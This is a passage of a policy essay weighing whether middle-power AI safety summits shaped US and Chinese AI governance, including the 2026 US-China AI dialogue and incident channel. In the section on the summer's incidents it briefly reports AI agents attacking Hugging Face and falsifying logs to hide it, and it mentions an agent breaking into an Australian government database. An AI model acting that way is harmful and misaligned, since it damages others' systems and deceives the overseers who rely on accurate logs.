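China had rules for generative AI before it attended any AI safety summit. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The summits therefore did not give China the idea of having officials review models before release, although its censors' concerns differ from Britain's.

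The risk categories in China's newer rules are better evidence of outside influence. Participants in a July 2026 dialogue, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that Chinese AI law now includes the international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and that these categories shape how officials track risks. If so, a report that Britain commissioned has affected how a great power classifies the dangers of AI. However, the claim comes from anonymous remarks at one meeting, and the participants disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought policymakers would take it seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American actions and model releases had already started to change their minds.

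China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its founders designed it mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. The middle powers' network probably gave China a reason to create the association, since China needed a representative to talk to foreign safety institutes. This is a plausible case of influence at the third level, but a modest one, because the association has no known authority over Chinese developers.

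Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before the first members signed up. China presents it as a way to help poorer countries build their own AI. Participants in the July dialogue thought it was mostly for show, because few prominent governments had signed, none of them Western, and the signatories had made no clear commitments. They also said China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models. Delegates at Bletchley had already complained that AI diplomacy was a rich countries' club. The organisation addresses that complaint, but it competes with the middle powers' forums for members.

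Chinese leaders also talk about control. During his September visit to Washington, Xi Jinping said the two countries should ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China had already asked for AI to remain "under human control" in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, so Xi probably did not take the phrase from the Nordic leaders' Call for Control, which they published only days before his Washington speech. If either side borrowed the wording, it was more likely the middle powers.

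### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

Thirteen days after the Bletchley summit closed, Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments should hold talks on AI. The first took place in Geneva in May 2024, but a year later the talks had lapsed. IANS reports that they resumed in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing.

AI was a minor subject of that visit. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government explicitly mentioned it in its account of the meeting. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the "uncertain promise" of new channels for dialogue, while Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. The visit's most useful result for AI was probably a date for another meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking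 President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) reports that Trump invited Xi, at the state dinner on 14 May, to visit the White House on 24 September.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Germany's DW. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

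The leaders' agreement, published at the end of that week, is very short. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the official versions side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Xi had accepted the new term.

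Neither version defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington started on such a domestic system in October, when Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" said that developers must report security incidents. Trump had announced the force after meeting the heads of the AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

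On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's purpose more fully, in remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgement in command. Ten days later he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that neither government put this in writing. In 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi had published their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

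Neither country has given anything up for these agreements. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China can also easily close a channel it has opened. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and that the two countries used it little after reviving it in late 2023.

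### Did Britain cause the American institute?

The timing allows for British influence on the American institute, though only narrowly. Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, and Harris announced the American one six days later. Six days is too short to design a government body, but the British had been planning their summit since June, and American officials knew that Harris would need something to announce there.

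The name of the US AI Safety Institute is the best evidence for British influence. Biden had given the testing work to NIST without creating a body for it, and two days later Harris announced one with the same name that Sunak had just used. The work itself appears to have American origins, since seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that their models would be tested before release by both their own staff and outsiders. Both governments could therefore have been drawing on the same companies and experts, in which case the shared name would be misleading evidence of British influence.

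Harris did not present the institute as a response to Britain's invitation. In her London speech, she argued for a wider view of AI risk than her hosts', one that included harms people were already suffering. This suggests that she was not trying only to please the British.

The rival explanation is that ChatGPT had alarmed the US administration, which would have arranged testing anyway. This is hard to dismiss, because the administration secured the companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023 and issued its executive order that October, both before the Bletchley summit. Without Bletchley, NIST might have done the testing through an ordinary programme and announced it months later. Britain probably deserves part of the credit for the date, the name and the separate institution, but much less for the decision to test.

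Some of those features mattered more than others in the long run. The Trump administration dropped the name, but a separate institution with staff and signed agreements is harder to abolish than a programme, and CAISI still existed when demand for testing returned. That demand came from the US government's worry in 2026 about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and had little to do with Britain. Trump's June order deals largely with cybersecurity.

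### Did anyone else cause the dialogue?

Finland and Norway's call cannot have caused the dialogue, because Bessent made his proposal a day before they launched it. The date of the leaders' meeting had been fixed since May. The Nordic effort may still have helped at the end, since Støre had been calling other leaders by 16 September and the agreement was not published until after the launch. But there is no sign that anyone in either delegation was thinking about the Nordic effort.

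The Bletchley summit has a better claim to have influenced the United States and China. The two governments first endorsed a common text on frontier AI there, and less than two weeks later Biden and Xi met and agreed to hold talks on AI. But their advisers had been preparing for that meeting for months and would have had AI on a long list of subjects. The 2024 talks then lapsed, so any influence from Bletchley would have had to last through a gap of about two years and a change of president.

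The joint text contains almost none of the ideas that middle powers had promoted. It does not mention thresholds, verification, independent evaluators or loss of control, and the word "incident" is too common to trace to a source. Bessent's remark about testing models before release is much more likely to have come from the American scheme for early access, which his own department helps to run, than from middle-power diplomacy. The remark does resemble the Bletchley plan, however, and he had taken part in Macron's Paris meeting the previous day.

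Officials on both sides explained the dialogue in terms of the relationship between their two countries. Bessent said that it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In remarks published by Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as part of the "constructive" strategic stability that the two leaders had agreed on, and said in the same answer that the UN should have the central role in global AI governance. Neither man had any reason to hide British or Norwegian influence, and acknowledging it might even have helped China present itself as a supporter of multilateralism, so the fact that neither mentioned it is some evidence against middle-power influence.

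### Incidents, companies, politics and rivalry

The AI incidents of the summer explain the content of the September agreement better than any summit does. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. By September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had each reported a similar case. After these incidents, Washington could easily imagine a Chinese agency mistaking a runaway American agent for an attack, and it proposed a remedy for that problem. The incidents cannot explain why the two governments were talking, because the talks had already resumed in May.

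The influence of company leaders' appeals is harder to assess. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records that Altman and Amodei both asked for ways to report serious incidents at the Security Council on 23 September. Bessent had made his proposal three days earlier, so those speeches did not prompt it. But the companies had been warning the administration for months, and they know more than any diplomat about how their agents fail. Trump accepted the part of their advice that was compatible with keeping the US lead. Amodei and Altman had also called for slower development, but he urged the industry not to slow down.

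Domestic politics accounts for the sharpest changes in American behaviour. The United States stopped signing most middle-power texts within weeks of Trump's inauguration, and no summit host had done anything in those weeks that would explain the change. The White House accord also suits an administration that dislikes regulation, because it is a voluntary deal between a president and six chief executives. China's Communist Party regulated chatbots early, and its desire for control at home explains more of those rules than the example of other countries does.

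Rivalry gives the United States and China each a reason to avoid a crisis started by accident, but it also stops them from agreeing to much else. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel cited by VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. Rivalry also explains why they dealt with each other directly, since an incident line to China is useful to the United States whether or not a country such as Finland approves of it.

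No single one of these causes explains the dialogue. Plausibly, the trade truce led the two governments to meet, the incidents gave them something to discuss, and their rivalry limited the result to a few lines. This explanation does not require any contribution from middle powers. They may still have contributed, but the burden of proof is on those who think they did.

### The case for influence

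The best argument for the middle powers is that they helped develop ideas and institutions that the United States and China could use later. When the Trump administration wanted early access to models in 2026, it could draw on an existing idea and on American testers who had been working for more than two years. Those testers had compared methods with colleagues from Britain, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere in a network that the Seoul summit helped to create. Triolo expects that technical staff would have to run the incident line between Washington and Beijing, and suggests that they might work through existing safety institutions, which the Bletchley summit helped to shape.

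A shared vocabulary also saves time, because American and Chinese officials defining an incident can start from categories of misuse and malfunction that both governments already use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency comes. Middle powers gave them some practice during the two years when the official talks had lapsed, because Americans and Chinese still met in Paris, Singapore and Geneva.

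The forums mattered at least once, in September, when France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States and China had to state their positions in public the day before Xi's visit. The Center on International Cooperation describes that week as governance at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes. It suggests that the three might eventually meet.

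This sort of influence leaves few traces. An official who learned in 2024 to ask for testing before release will not cite the Bletchley chair's summary in 2026. The four tests are therefore biased against detecting it, so a lack of evidence does not show that the sponsors had no effect.

### The case against

One could use this argument to excuse almost any failure. If every American testing scheme counts as a late result of Bletchley, nothing the United States does can show that Bletchley failed. A fairer test is to look at what happened when middle powers asked for something specific.

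Middle powers have had little success in changing American or Chinese behaviour. They asked for shared thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, but neither government has adopted one. Ministers asked for international cooperation on testing, but the White House told American companies to withhold their newest models from the British institute. The Nordic leaders asked for an international institution, and the United States rejected global governance two days later. China has been more polite but has conceded no more. The Chinese companies that signed commitments at Seoul had still not published safety frameworks long after the deadline, and Beijing is not known to have pressed them to do so.

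Both powers have also built institutions that mostly serve themselves. The American scheme gives early access to American agencies, and China's organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai. The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing, and the published agreement gives no third country a right to a warning. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government database, as one did in Australia, Washington might now call Beijing, but an ally in the same position would depend on American goodwill for a warning.

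The case against middle-power influence is stronger on decisions, since no important choice by either great power since 2023 clearly required a middle power's initiative, except possibly the form and timing of the American institute. The case for influence is stronger on tools, meaning test methods, trained staff and common terms. Tools matter only when a government decides to use them, but both governments had more reason to do so after the summer of 2026.

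### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all the evidence here comes from speeches, official summaries and press reports, which were written for an audience. Internal records could change this assessment considerably. For the American institute, the useful records are Commerce Department and White House drafts from between June and October 2023. If one of them proposed a separate institute before Britain planned its summit, that would limit Britain's influence to the choice of a date and a name. A note saying that the vice president needed an announcement for London would suggest that Britain had more influence. The public can request President Biden's White House records from January 2030, although classified ones may stay closed longer.

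The gap in the evidence about the dialogue falls between May and September 2026. The public does not know who first suggested an incident line, whether the idea predates the Hugging Face attack, or whether American officials had seen a draft of the Nordic call. On the Chinese side, the open questions are who brought the safety report's categories into the drafting of Chinese law and whether the safety association helped prepare the talks. Researchers are unlikely to find those answers in Chinese archives soon enough to be useful.

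Interviews would be quicker, but former officials tend to give allies and themselves too much credit. The safest way to avoid this bias is to ask people with no stake in the answer, such as the technical staff who drafted CAISI's testing agreements, which documents they worked from.
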